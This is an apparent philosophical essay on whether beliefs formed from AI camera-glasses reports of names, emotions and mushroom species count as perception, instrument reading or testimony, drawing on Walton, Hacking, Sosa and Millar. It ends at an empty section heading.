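# Is AI-mediated perception seeing, measuring, or being told?

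## How an AI report of a scene becomes a person's belief

AI-mediated perception is the use of an AI system to find out what is in front of a camera or microphone, such as who a person is, how they seem to feel, or what an object is. These systems run on phones, security cameras and, increasingly, glasses. A perceptual report is any name, emotion word, object label or description that such a system produces about a scene its sensors recorded. Philosophers have long studied how people learn about a scene by seeing it, reading an instrument or being told about it. Perceptual reports share something with each of the three, and philosophers can reasonably disagree about which, if any, explains when a person is justified in believing such a report.

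A woman wears camera glasses with a small display in the lens. On a woodland path she meets a man she has never seen before, carrying a basket of mushrooms. The display shows "Peter Lund", then "angry", and, when she looks into the basket, "chanterelle". She now believes that the man is Peter Lund, that he is angry, and that his mushrooms are chanterelles, which are edible but have poisonous lookalikes. She could not have learned his name just by looking at him, but she would have had some impression of his mood and, if she knew mushrooms, would have identified those too.

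### From light to a word

All of these reports start with a sensor, a grid of cells that each turn the light falling on them into a number. A neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable parameters, converts these numbers into a shorter list of numbers called features. Developers fit the parameters to examples so that images that are alike in the relevant respect get similar features. The next step depends on the kind of report.

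Face-recognition glasses identify a person by comparing their face with faces on file. Perera, Pantidi and Regenbrecht (2026) describe a working pair in *Why Do You Know That About Me?* They ran the study at the University of Otago with 54 participants, most of them students, in a café that stayed open to the public. Beforehand, they took two one-minute videos of each participant's face, from different angles and in different light, and extracted three frames per second. Software cropped each frame to the face. A neural network then turned each crop into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that characterises the face, and the researchers stored the embeddings under the participant's name.

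In the café, the glasses only passed camera images over Bluetooth to the wearer's phone, which streamed them to a server. The server computed an embedding for the face in view and looked for the best match on file. If f(x) is the embedding of the new face and e_i is a stored embedding of person i, a system of this type picks the person for whom the distance ‖f(x) − e_i‖ is smallest. Some stored face is always the closest, even when the person in view is not on file, so designers add a threshold, a distance beyond which the system gives no name. The Otago glasses displayed "Unknown" for members of the public whom the researchers had not registered.

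Even when a system matches a face correctly, the text it displays can mislead the wearer. In the Otago study, the system used the matched name to look up a description in a database. Some descriptions were the participants' own words, at most 80 characters long. The researchers had compiled others by hand from the results of PimEyes, a commercial search engine for faces, and told participants only afterwards that the glasses had not fetched them live from the web. Café staff could register with fictional details, so a correct match might bring up false text. "Unknown" could mean either that the server had no match or that it had one and withheld it, because the study gave some wearers fewer privileges than others. One of the less privileged wearers suggested to the researchers that his glasses had frozen. After each successful match, the system stopped scanning for three seconds so that slight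 movements would not wipe the name. A wearer who turned to somebody else in that time would still have seen the previous person's name.

"Angry" and "chanterelle" typically come from a different design, a dedicated classifier with a fixed list of categories. Nobody needs a picture of Peter Lund's anger on file. Developers train the network on many labelled photographs, adjusting its parameters until its outputs agree with the labels that people have supplied. For a new image the network computes a number z_k for each category k, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns these numbers into scores that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

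p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The system displays the name of the category with the highest score if that score clears the threshold. Because the scores must add up to 1, each one reflects only how well a category fits compared with the others on the list. The system may label a man squinting into low sun "angry" because "angry" fits his face better than "happy" or "afraid" does. It gives a mushroom whose species is missing from the list the name of a species that is on it, unless no score clears the threshold.

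A vision-language model, by contrast, converts the image into numerical vectors, combines them with the user's question, and generates an answer piece by piece. At each step it computes probabilities for the next piece of text, given the image, the question and the answer so far. It doesn't need a fixed list of emotions or fungi. The same basket might yield "yellow mushrooms", "these look like chanterelles" or a recipe, depending on the question and partly on chance. Because the probabilities are for pieces of text, none of them is straightforwardly a score for the claim that this man is angry. Any caution usually appears as hedged wording ("he seems upset") rather than as no answer when a score falls below a threshold. The answer can also include things the camera never recorded, because the model has learned from its training data which things tend to occur together.

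Builders can chain these designs together. Perera and colleagues describe how two undergraduates streamed video from Ray-Ban Meta glasses to a face detector, searched for each face on PimEyes, looked up the results in sources such as voter registration records, and had a language model write up the person's name, address and phone number. A wearer would have read one smooth paragraph, even though errors could have entered in at least four of the steps that produced it.

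### What consumer devices report in late 2026

Object labels and scene descriptions are now ordinary consumer features. Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* notes that Meta sells several lines of camera glasses and that wearers can ask its assistant to comment on what they are looking at. Google's first glasses built around its Gemini model go on sale on 10 December 2026. KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, a CNN story, describes a demonstration in which a reporter had Gemini suggest a drink from a list of ingredients on a table. The same story reports that EssilorLuxottica, Meta's eyewear partner, sold 7 million pairs of AI glasses in 2025.

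Blind people and people with low vision account for much of the serious use of AI-mediated perception. For them, the AI's report often replaces looking at the scene, so they cannot check it by looking. *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (Digital Matters, 2026) covers a Google feature that describes what an Android phone's camera has in view. In Detroit, two organisations for blind people gave 20 pairs of Ray-Ban Meta glasses to veterans with vision loss, according to *Partnership gifts Ray-Ban Meta Glasses to blind veterans in Detroit* (Lindblom, 2026). *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand* (Mirchandani, 2026) summarises a University of Maryland study which found that Be My AI, an app that describes pictures, often gives blind users a long answer when they want one particular detail.

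The largest companies have held back reports that name people. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, confirmed in July 2026 that the company was considering face identification for its glasses. *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes an interview in which he described "who's in the room with me?" as blind users' most frequent request and added that they were asking only about people they already knew. A month earlier, WIRED had found code for such a feature, called NameTag, in the glasses' companion app. *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reported that the feature did not appear to be switched on, and *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta removed the code a day after the discovery.

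Google, by contrast, has no plans for face recognition, now or later, according to what Shahram Izadi, who runs its glasses division, told CNN. His *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026) lists face redaction among the product's protections. When a wearer asks Gemini about a scene, the glasses should blot out bystanders' faces before the model processes the image. Because the redaction happens before the model extracts features, it affects emotion words as well as names. An answer to "is he angry?" could draw on Peter Lund's posture and surroundings but not on his face. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*, cautions that the redaction is still a design intention that buyers should test, and adds that Google's app store bans apps that use the camera for real-time facial identification.

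Smaller firms do sell products that name people, within limits. Envision, a maker of assistive technology, advertises glasses that recognise "familiar faces". In an older account of the company's app, the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) explains that users first teach the app a face, such as a spouse's. Envision reports in *All we had, as far as we could* (2026) that the app reached nearly a million people. Combs (2026) reports in *Envision to end operations and stop product development* that the firm will close if it finds no partner. BriteAI's *AI Glasses for Vision* promises blind customers that they will know who is nearby and notice "subtle expressions", but this is an advertisement and therefore weak evidence that the glasses can report emotions.

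The woman on the path could therefore get "chanterelle" from mainstream glasses, and something like "angry" from a niche product if its advertising is accurate. Getting "Peter Lund" is harder, because a product that recognises only the faces its owner has taught it cannot name a stranger. Someone else would need to have put his face on file, as the researchers did at Otago.

### The display and the man

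When she reads "Peter Lund" and comes to believe that this man is Peter Lund, she has to perceive the output correctly, which includes attaching it to the right man if several are in view. The output also has to be connected with the man in a way that makes it worth believing. No party to the debate denies that ordinary perception connects her with the display. The dispute is about the connection between the display and the man, since a person can see a report without seeing what it describes, as when she reads about a fire in a newspaper.

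Suppose the server had failed and sent the name Peter Lund at random, and the man really was Peter Lund. Her belief would be true, but she would not know who he was. She would lack warrant, which is whatever makes a true belief knowledge rather than a lucky guess. "Warrant" can also mean, more loosely, the justification a belief has. A defeater is information that removes or weakens warrant. It can count against the belief itself, as when the man answers to another name, or against its source, as when she learns that the display keeps showing old names for three seconds.

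Philosophers disagree about how much of this a believer has to know. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. On the simplest version, a wearer whose glasses are accurate is justified in believing what they report, even if she has no idea how accurate they are. Opponents reply that she must also have a reason to think the glasses are accurate, because without one she can't tell accurate glasses from inaccurate ones.

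### A window, a thermometer and a friend

Someone who looks at a tree through a window sees the tree. What she sees depends counterfactually on the tree from moment to moment, so if a branch had moved, her view would have changed with it. She does not infer the tree from a belief about the glass, and on most views she needs no evidence that the window is in order, only the absence of defeaters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* discusses a case that challenges this account. A person finds herself in unfamiliar surroundings and seems to see objects through a window, but has nothing to rule out that the "window" is a television screen showing a magnified image of somewhere far away. If she may still trust her eyes, then perceptual belief requires very little prior evidence. A display in a lens is partly like the window and partly like the screen.

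A thermometer's user sees a number and forms a belief about the air. This is instrument-based belief, which is formed by relying on a device's read-out. The number depends on the temperature, much as the view of a tree depends on the tree, but it does not look like warmth or cold, so the user has to know what the scale means. It also matters that somebody has compared the device with a known standard and corrected it, a procedure called instrument calibration. Unlike a person, a thermometer has no opinions and no motive to mislead.

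A friend who comes in and says "it's freezing out" is giving an opinion and may have a motive. A belief that relies on what a speaker says is called testimony-based, and philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about what justifies it. David Hume held that people are right to believe witnesses only because they have observed that witnesses' reports usually turn out to be true. On his view, the hearer reasons that the friend says it is freezing, that such people have mostly been right about such things, and that it is probably freezing. This view is called reductionism, and it requires the hearer to have evidence of the speaker's reliability that does not itself rest on testimony. Thomas Reid objected that small children rightly trust speakers before they have any record to reason from. Anti-reductionists follow Reid and hold that testimony has default warrant, which lasts until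 the hearer has a reason for doubt, called a defeater. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few philosophers now defend Hume's position in full, though a number still require some positive reason to trust the speaker. Even Reid, who compared testimony with perception, saw a difference, since hearers rely on another person's authority, which people do not do when they see something for themselves.

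### What depends on the choice

A mistake about the mushrooms could be serious. If the glasses are like a window, the woman may believe "chanterelle" straight away, provided nothing seems wrong. If they are like a thermometer, she should have some reason to think that the system works on wild mushrooms in woodland light, or that someone competent has checked that it does. If they are like a friend, a reductionist would want a track record that she has observed herself, while an anti-reductionist would let her accept the word at once, provided a machine can be a speaker.

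Her reasons for doubt also depend on whether she treats the AI as a window, an instrument or a friend. She can usually notice fog or smears on a window. An instrument can fail with no visible sign. If the basket holds a species that the classifier has no category for, it may still output "chanterelle", and that label looks the same as a correct one. With a friend, she would ask whether the friend is competent and honest, and whether the friend gains anything from being believed. She could also ask the friend a follow-up question, which a vision-language model will answer but a classifier that outputs only a label will not.

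Then suppose she cooks the mushrooms and falls ill. People who misjudge what they see through a clean window are mostly to blame themselves. A bad reading is the fault of either the manufacturer, who calibrated the device poorly, or the user, who took it outside the conditions it was made for. A friend who confidently names a mushroom is responsible for the claim. Glasses can't be responsible for anything, so if their report is like the friend's, she has to find a person or company that takes responsibility for the word on the display. It is not obvious that the company that sold the glasses ever agreed to do that.

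## The view that users see through the system

People who wear spectacles see the path in front of them, and most people would say that we also see things through binoculars. If we can see through lenses, perhaps we can also see through a camera, a processor and a display. The woman on the woodland path would then see more with her glasses than without them. Her warrant for believing what the display shows would be perceptual, and she could believe it as readily as her own eyes.

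### Seeing the dead in photographs

The philosopher Kendall Walton (1984) argued in *Transparent Pictures* that someone who looks at a photograph of a dead relative sees the relative. Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, quote his warning that he means this literally and is not describing an impression of seeing or a substitute for the person. Walton calls photographs "transparent" because, like mirrors, telescopes and microscopes, they let people see things they could not see unaided.

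If the relative had smiled, the photograph would show a smile. A careful painting might also depend on its sitter in this way, but only through the painter's beliefs. A painter who wrongly believes that the sitter has a scar will paint one, but the same mistake by a photographer will not put a scar in the photograph. Eyesight is like the camera in this respect, since what we see of the relative does not depend on anyone else's beliefs. *Generative AI and photographic transparency* (Magnus, 2023) cites a later formulation of Walton's that works as a test: if the object changed but everybody's beliefs stayed the same, would the picture change too?

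Gregory Currie, another philosopher, describes the contrast as one between trace and testimony. A photograph is a trace of its object, like a footprint or a death mask, whereas a painting is testimony about what the painter thought the object was like. In *Photographically based knowledge*, Cavedon-Taylor (2013) concludes from this that photographs supply perceptual knowledge and handmade pictures supply testimonial knowledge. Accepting this doesn't require believing that anyone literally sees the dead in photographs. As Magnus reports the position, people believe by default what a photograph shows and can learn from it something the photographer never noticed, while a painting can only pass on what the painter already knew.

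By this standard, perceptual reports look like traces. Any opinion the man with the basket may have had about his mushrooms had no effect on the display. People did label the photographs used to train the classifier, so human beliefs shaped the output indirectly. Magnus answers a similar worry about AI-generated pictures of Abraham Lincoln by saying that the engineers' beliefs about algorithms and data sets influenced the picture, but their beliefs about Lincoln played no more part than the user's did. The labellers' beliefs were likewise about other mushrooms, not the ones in the basket. This defence fails for the name "Peter Lund", because somebody typed it next to that face. If they had the wrong man, the glasses would show the wrong name however well the camera worked.

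Heavy processing does not by itself prevent users from seeing through a system. Vivian Mizrahi, who defends Walton in *Seeing Through Photographs* (2021), extends his argument to digital cameras, reasoning that each pixel still depends on light that the lens has selected. Magnus adds that copying preserves whatever access the original gave. In the 1890s *McClure's Magazine* printed a halftone of a photograph of a daguerreotype of the young Lincoln, and anyone who could see Lincoln in the daguerreotype could see him in the magazine.

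Ian Hacking's "Do We See Through a Microscope?" (1981) supports the view in a different way. Hacking pointed out that a powerful microscope forms its image from light that the specimen has diffracted, so it is not much like a window. Biologists still have good reason to believe in what they see with it. They can push a needle into a cell and watch the wall give way. They can also examine the same structure with microscopes that work on unrelated physical principles, and it would be an absurd coincidence if all of them produced the same false pattern.

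Users of AI systems can do a little of this checking. A wearer can turn a mushroom over and see whether the label changes. But agreement between two AI models is weaker evidence than agreement between two kinds of microscope, because both models may have learned from the same photographs. Hacking also thought of a microscope's image as a map of the specimen, which a one-word label is not.

### Where is the thing?

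Many philosophers agree that photographs are special but deny that anyone sees things through them. Currie and Noël Carroll objected that people who see a thing can place it in relation to themselves, whereas a photograph of Lincoln gives its viewer no idea where Lincoln is. Walton replied that someone can see a carnation through a long series of mirrors without having any idea where the flower is.

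Cohen and Meskin rescue the objection by dropping any reference to what the viewer believes. They use "information" in a statistical sense. A working thermometer carries information about a room because

P(room is at 72°F | thermometer reads 72°F) ≫ P(room is at 72°F | thermometer does not read 72°F)

and because it would have given a different reading if the room had been warmer. They propose that a person sees an object through some process only if that kind of process carries information about where the object is relative to her. Mirrors do, even in a long series, since moving the carnation would change the reflection. A photograph doesn't, because its owner can carry it across the room without changing the picture. Cohen and Meskin extend this to live video. Even if a cable ties a monitor to one spot, somebody could have bought a longer cable and moved the monitor, and the picture would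 have stayed the same.

This objection is weaker against camera glasses than against photographs. The camera sits on the wearer's head, and the image changes when she turns or steps back, so a live magnified view in the lens would seem to meet Cohen and Meskin's condition. They rule out photographs for failing this condition, though they say that meeting it is not enough for seeing. A name in a fixed corner of the lens, like the ones that lingered on the Otago glasses, does not meet the condition.

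### The machine that prints descriptions

Walton himself supplied the strongest counterexample to the view that users see through AI labels. Near the end of his essay he imagines a machine that detects the light from a scene and prints out a description of it. The printout doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about the scene, so it passes the test that paintings fail. Walton still thinks it obvious that a person reading the printout does not see the scene. He concludes that seeing also depends on which things people tend to confuse. "A house is easily confused with a horse or a hearse", he writes, when the information comes in words, as are a cat with a cot and a madam with a madman. People who look at the things themselves, or at pictures of them, are more likely to confuse a house with a barn and a cat with a puppy. *AI can’t let me see Karl Marx* (2022), a blog post by Magnus, quotes the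 passage more fully.

Walton is writing here about how the person who receives the information might confuse one thing with another. Cohen and Meskin take his point to be that photographs preserve real similarities between objects. Things that look alike produce photographs that look alike, so a viewer who misidentifies an object will usually mistake it for something similar. Someone reading a description might confuse "house" with "horse", which are similar only as words.

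This requirement also means that a trace of something need not let anyone see it. In *Looking Again through Photographs*, a reply to Edwin Martin, Walton discusses footprints and seismograms, which their causes produce as mechanically as a scene produces a photograph. Martin had objected that nobody sees a walker through a footprint. An AI report could likewise be a trace of a scene without giving anyone a view of it.

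Popular Photography's *Descriptive Camera* (2012) covers a device by Matt Richardson with the same kind of output as Walton's machine. It took a photo and printed a description instead of the image. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, wrote the descriptions for $1.25 each, and each took three to six minutes to arrive. The worker's beliefs about the scene determined the text, so the printed slip was testimony. A vision-language model could now produce an identical slip without a worker. In either case, the reader would not see the scene and couldn't tell from the slip which device had printed it.

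### A label, an outline and a zoomed picture

A classifier tends to confuse things that look alike to it. If it wrongly labels a mushroom "chanterelle", the mushroom is probably some other yellow, funnel-shaped fungus, and a person might make the same mistake by looking. But the wearer receives the label as a word, so she is also open to the confusions Walton associates with words. She may misread "Peter Lind" as "Peter Lund", though the two men look nothing alike. The word also doesn't show how close the decision was. A doubtful specimen looks doubtful in a photograph, but its label looks the same as a perfect specimen's. When a vision-language model mentions something that was never in view, the mistake may not come from a similarity in either looks or spelling.

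Smart (2021), in *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind*, gives a real example of a verbal confusion. His app for Microsoft's HoloLens headset photographs the painting in front of the wearer, gets keywords for it from Google's image-recognition service, looks up the first five in a database derived from Wikipedia, and displays a title and an artist beside the painting. The app correctly identified 12 of the 14 paintings for which Smart lists results. For Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss*, it returned Francesco Hayez's *The Kiss*. Nobody would confuse the two by looking, since Klimt's lovers are wrapped in flat gold pattern and Hayez's stand in medieval dress by a stone stair. The error occurred because the app searched by title and the two paintings have the same one.

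An outline that a car draws on the windscreen around a pedestrian is a better candidate for sight. The line moves as the pedestrian and the car move, so it carries information about where the pedestrian is relative to the driver. The system's mistakes depend largely on how things look, so it may outline a man on a poster or miss somebody in dark clothes against a hedge. In daylight the driver sees the pedestrian anyway, and the line just points the pedestrian out. At night, with a thermal camera supplying the data, the line may be all she can see. If it follows the body closely enough to show a raised arm, there is a fair case that she sees the pedestrian by means of it. If the system instead draws a standard box around whatever it classifies as a person, she sees a box and has to rely on the classifier to know what is in it.

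AI-enhanced zoom has the opposite fault to a label. When a phone magnifies a scene beyond what its lens can resolve, a generative model can fill in the missing detail. The result looks like a photograph, and people who misjudge it will make the same kinds of mistakes they make when looking at things directly. But some of the detail doesn't depend on the scene. The fine plumage on a distant bird may come from pictures of other birds, so if this bird had lost a feather, the image might well still show that feather.

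Magnus considers a composite in which a photographed hat is pasted onto a photograph of Lincoln. On Walton's account, the viewer sees Lincoln and sees a hat, but does not see Lincoln wearing a hat. Similarly, a person looking at the zoomed picture might see the bird's outline and position but not its plumage, and she could not tell which of these features she was seeing. Hopkins, in *Factive pictorial experience*, reports an older worry that digital photographs are closer to handmade pictures because they are so easy to manipulate. AI zoom adds to this worry because it can alter a picture without anyone deciding to.

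### Does sight need a picture?

Defenders of the view can reply that seeing doesn't require a picture. David Lewis suggested in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision* that a person might see even if the scene caused visual experiences that didn't match it, provided the mismatch was systematic and he knew how to infer the scene from them. Sensory substitution devices, which present a camera's image to a blind person through another sense, come close to the case Lewis described. In the late 1960s Paul Bach-y-Rita connected a camera to 400 vibrating points in the back of a chair. Once they had practiced and could move the camera themselves, some users described objects as in front of them rather than on their skin. A later system, the vOICe, turns images into sound, using pitch for height and loudness for brightness.

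Ophelia Deroy and Malika Auvray objected in 2012 that using such a device resembles reading more than seeing. Practised readers go straight from letters to meaning, but they still see the letters, and their skill builds on a sense they already had. Users of the vOICe likewise still hear the sounds. If Deroy and Auvray are right, a wearer who takes in "angry" without effort has no reason to think she is seeing anger, because fluent reading is effortless too.

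Their objection is even stronger against AI labels than against the devices they had in mind. The vOICe preserves much of the layout of a scene, and similar shapes produce similar sounds, so its users should confuse things that look alike, as Walton requires. The spoken word "chanterelle" preserves none of the scene's layout, and mushrooms that look alike need not have names that sound alike.

### When the device is part of the user

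A bolder reply treats the device as part of the user. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that the mind can extend beyond the skull. Their example is Otto, a man with memory loss who keeps a museum's address in a notebook. In their view, Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up. As Smart recounts their conditions, the user must have the resource reliably at hand, find it easy to consult, and endorse what it provides more or less automatically. Smart then imagines Gustav, who walks round a gallery wearing the HoloLens, and Frida, who has learned about the same paintings in the ordinary way. They give the same answers to every question. Smart argues that if Frida knows who painted the *Mona Lisa*, so does Gustav.

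Gustav can catch most mistakes because the app displays a reference picture beside the real painting. When Hayez's lovers appear next to Klimt's, he rejects the result. Smart considers the objection that a user who checks every result isn't endorsing it automatically. He answers that the check is only a filter. Anyone who knows which results Gustav will accept can predict what he will say and do, which is what people need when they attribute beliefs to him. Smart adds that Gustav may stop checking if the app proves reliable.

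The filter would be much less useful for identifying mushrooms in the woods. A reference picture is enough to tell which of two paintings is on the wall, but a poisonous lookalike will also resemble the reference picture of a chanterelle. Smart also concedes that Gustav would not notice if a system paired the right picture with the wrong title.

Augmented reality glasses that labelled objects instantly, without a request, would meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions more easily than Smart's app, which took four to eight seconds to answer. But the better the glasses blend their additions into the scene, the harder it is for a wearer to tell those additions from the scene itself. People walking the same path with different software might also disagree about what was there, with no easy way to find out why.

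If Smart's argument succeeds, it makes the report part of the wearer's own knowledge, but it does not show that Gustav sees who painted the picture. Otto's notebook stands in for his memory, and a person who remembers a man's name doesn't see the name in the man's face.

### When the label contradicts the eye

Seeing appeals to people partly because it lets them find things out for themselves. Keith Harris (2024), in *AI or Your Lying Eyes*, suspects that most people who want to know the weather would rather look out of the window than ask a partner who has just come in, even if both would give them knowledge. Videos on phones and social media let people see many more things for themselves. Deepfakes, videos in which software has put one person's likeness over another's, make this footage less trustworthy. Harris argues that automated detectors, which many people hope will solve the problem,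 may be worse than the deepfakes themselves.

A forgery detector is useful because it can respond to signs that people don't perceive. If forgeries become good enough, a user will be looking at a video that seems real but is labeled "fake", and looking harder won't help. To get the right answer, she has to set aside what she seems to see and defer to a system she doesn't understand.

Harris doesn't think relying on others is bad in itself. On the account he prefers, people keep their epistemic autonomy, or control over what they believe, when their choice of whom to rely on reflects their beliefs and values. Few users know enough about a detector to choose it this way. Doctors who use diagnostic AI are better placed, because their training can cover how reliable it is, its subject is seldom political, and it handles a narrow kind of data. Video, by contrast, can show anything, so someone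 who defers to detectors has to accept that a very general way of forming beliefs is no longer good enough. Harris fears that this will weaken people's trust in their own senses.

His evidence for such a broad effect is indirect. He cites experiments in which warnings about deepfakes made people less willing to believe genuine videos too. He also allows that a detector may simply prompt someone to look again, and that comparing her judgements with its outputs may improve them. The argument applies only to some perceptual reports. A wearer who reads "Peter Lund" beside a stranger's face gives up no judgement of her own, since she had none. If she reads "angry" beside a face that looks tired to her, she has to decide whether to trust the word or her eyes, and the right choice depends partly on how often each is right. But if she trusts the word, she can't also say that the glasses helped her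 to see the person's mood.

### Where a display can work like a window

Live magnifiers, contrast enhancers and night-vision displays fit the view. They change with the scene, and the mistakes people make with them are mostly mistakes of looking. When the camera is on the wearer's head, they also track where things are. Outlines that follow a body's contour come close. Names, emotion words, species labels and spoken descriptions don't fit, and neither does the detail that a generative model adds to a zoomed picture. A single pair of glasses can do both at once, for example by showing a word beside a magnified face, so it makes more sense to ask about each use than about the product. *On virtual transparency* similarly concludes that virtual reality is not transparent as a medium, although particular uses of it may be.

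Where this view applies, people may trust a device as they trust a window, but this trust is sensible only if they can tell what kind of image they are looking at. Cohen and Meskin argue in *Photography and Its Epistemic Values* that photographs are valuable partly because people can typically recognise them as carrying information. If an enhanced picture looks like an ordinary photograph, people trust it in the same way, including the parts that a model invented.

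Oversight of window-like systems should focus on whether the display follows the scene. Testers can move an object, hide it or replace it with an unusual one, and measure how quickly and accurately the image changes. A display could score well on average accuracy and still lag by a second or straighten a bent signpost. Makers should mark generated detail, keep added words and lines visibly distinct from the camera image, and let the user return to the plain view at once.

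They also need to test what happens when the system adds nothing. Harris cites research finding that when a platform labels some false stories, people find the unlabelled false ones more believable. Similarly, a driver used to the system's outlines may assume an unmarked stretch of road is empty, even when a pedestrian is plainly visible through the windscreen.

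## The view that users read an instrument

A parent who reads 38.2°C on a thermometer can know that her child has a fever without seeing the fever. Names, emotion words and species labels may give knowledge in the same way. If so, the woman on the woodland path can learn the species without seeing it through her glasses or treating the glasses as a speaker. She needs a device that works and some assurance that it works. Philosophers who write about instruments disagree mostly about how strong that assurance must be.

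### What the user has to know

Keith Lehrer requires the most of the user. To learn from an instrument, she must accept that it is trustworthy and that its output is true, and she must be able to defend this acceptance against objections. If two people read and believe the same correct figure on a dial, but only one understands the instrument, then only that person knows the figure is correct. Lehrer requires less of someone wearing reading glasses, who need only trust her own eyes. If a device supplies information she could not otherwise get, she must also accept the theory behind it.

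Both rules apply to camera glasses. The woman can trust her eyes while the glasses magnify, but when they display "chanterelle", she should be able to answer a companion who asks whether the system can tell a chanterelle from a jack-o'-lantern, a poisonous lookalike. Few buyers would be able to answer. Lehrer also leaves it unclear how much of the system's inner workings she must understand. This matters for a neural network because even its developers often can't say what in a photograph decided the label.

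The ethicist Alex London has pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Alvarado (2023), in *AI as an Epistemic Technology*, replies that whether such reliance is acceptable depends on who is asking. A patient may accept such a recommendation from a doctor, but a doctor who consults a radiologist expects better reasons, as would many informed patients outside an emergency. By that standard, the wearer may also ask for reasons, though she could use only those about the system's results.

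Ernest Sosa asks for less, setting two conditions that Iizuka (2024) describes in *Taking It Not at Face Value*. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have a non-arbitrary basis for assuming that it is. For Sosa, a device is reliable, roughly, if it would not easily have given its output unless that output were true. The user's basis can be her own experience of good results or someone else's word, and she need not know how the device works. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, quote Sosa's remark that the man in the street uses satellite navigation and mobile phones "with little or no awareness" of the other devices they depend on.

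Suppose the woman's glasses have correctly named forty plants in her garden. That gives her reason to trust them about garden plants, but little reason to trust them about fungi in a wood. Alvarado makes a similar point about technologies, that good reason to trust a method is not automatically reason to trust something new derived from it. How easily she can build up a record also depends on the kind of report. The man will probably tell her if the name is wrong, but she may never find out if "angry" is wrong. With a mushroom, she finds out from an expert or by falling ill, so she will have to rely on tests that other people ran. Sosa's view allows this, and so does Sanford Goldberg's. Goldberg holds that relying on a thermometer is only as good as the user's own grounds for it, such as a record she has observed or reasons to trust the manufacturer.

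### Words as instruments

Sosa also argues that testimony presupposes knowledge from instruments, so it may seem circular to support trust in instruments with other people's word. A hearer has no direct access to a speaker's thoughts, so she uses language as an instrument to tell from sounds or marks what the speaker thinks. When a friend says "it's freezing out", the hearer relies on the fact that the friend would not easily have said this without thinking it was freezing. Sosa accepts that people must trust this instrument implicitly before they can gather any testimony, including testimony about thermometers.

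If he is right, the friend and the thermometer are more alike than they seemed. It would also matter less that the glasses display words while a thermometer displays numbers.

Freiman and Miller object that people say many false things, so if testimony gave knowledge only by being generally reliable, it would give none. But the sentence they quote from Sosa is about whether an utterance shows what the speaker thinks or says, and it can do that even when the speaker is wrong about the weather. The friend's report has two links, one from the words to the thought and another from the thought to the weather. On the instrument view, the glasses have no thought, so the wearer relies entirely on a single link between the word and the scene and can't make up for a weakness there by judging somebody's honesty.

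### Telling deer from their tracks

Alan Millar doubts that ordinary users have the general evidence that some accounts demand of them. His *Knowledge and Reasons for Belief* compares reading an instrument with recognising tracks. A walker who knows deer tracks when she sees them can tell that deer have passed, though she sees no deer and may have no evidence for a generalisation about such marks. Someone trained to use a thermometer can likewise tell a patient's temperature by applying the technique. People learn to tell from wet streets that it has rained by learning to distinguish the wetness rain leaves from the wetness a street-cleaning vehicle leaves, much as they learn to recognise goldfinches. His later chapter *Knowledge from Perceived Indicators and Background Knowledge* adds that a person recognises both the indicator and what it indicates.

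The generalisation behind such a skill can be false. Millar imagines a community where only police officers live in houses of a certain style, and the residents alter a house once no officer lives there. Unknown to them, other communities have identical houses with no police in them. A local who believes that every such house belongs to an officer is mistaken, but she can still tell from a house in her own community that an officer lives there, because the environment is favourable.

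The woman on the path easily recognises the word "chanterelle". Recognising what it indicates is harder, because a wrong label looks just like a right one, whereas the wrong sort of wetness often looks different. This doesn't refute the view, because a wrong thermometer reading also looks like a right one, and nurses still know their patients' temperatures. They have a technique for using thermometers, and they use them where thermometers work. A wearer could develop a technique too, such as photographing the underside of a mushroom as well as the cap, and ignoring a name displayed just after she turns to somebody else.

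She can do less about the environment. If chanterelles are the only yellow, funnel-shaped fungi in this wood, the label may be a good indicator. If jack-o'-lanterns grow in the next valley and the system labels them "chanterelle" too, she loses the ability when she walks there, though nothing on the display changes. Millar's account suits a practised user in familiar surroundings, such as a blind person who has used one app in the same kitchen for years. Sosa's is more useful to somebody who has just bought the glasses, because it gives her a reason to look for test results before she has any skill to rely on.

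### What makes a reading a measurement

Nurses can get by with so little knowledge because other people have done a lot of work on thermometers. For a reading to count as a measurement, somebody has to define the quantity and maintain a standard for comparison. The second, for instance, is defined as the duration of 9,192,631,770 periods of a particular radiation from caesium-133 atoms. The standard for the metre was once a metal bar kept at a constant temperature. Freiman and Miller, drawing on work by Eran Tal, explain that the standard for time comes from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, which takes a weighted average of several atomic clocks. Clocks that drift too far from the rest are recalibrated.

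Calibration relates an ordinary device's readings to the standard. The maker should also state an uncertainty, such as plus or minus 0.1°C, and the range in which the device can be used. Mercury freezes at about −39°C, so a mercury thermometer will not work on the coldest Siberian nights.

The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes early water and mercury thermometers that agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath. Nobody had a correct thermometer to check them against, so scientists adjusted the instruments based on what they believed caused the discrepancy, picked the ones they judged best, and used those to develop the next generation. Freiman and Miller conclude that an instrument's reliability depends on people who keep designing, calibrating and maintaining it, and on users who follow the rules for using it.

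A species label can meet some of these requirements. Biologists define species, and specimens identified by experts can serve as a standard. Calibration is harder. The owner of a thermometer that reads 0.3 degrees high can subtract 0.3, but developers who compare a classifier's labels with the experts' usually get an accuracy figure, which they can't use to correct an individual label. The softmax score is relative to the species on the list, so it is not a stated uncertainty in the thermometer-maker's sense. A range of use would have to name the species, lighting and distances that the testers covered. With "angry", even the definition is a problem, because the label may track scowls rather than anger. That would be a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is named after.

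### When the instrument has learned

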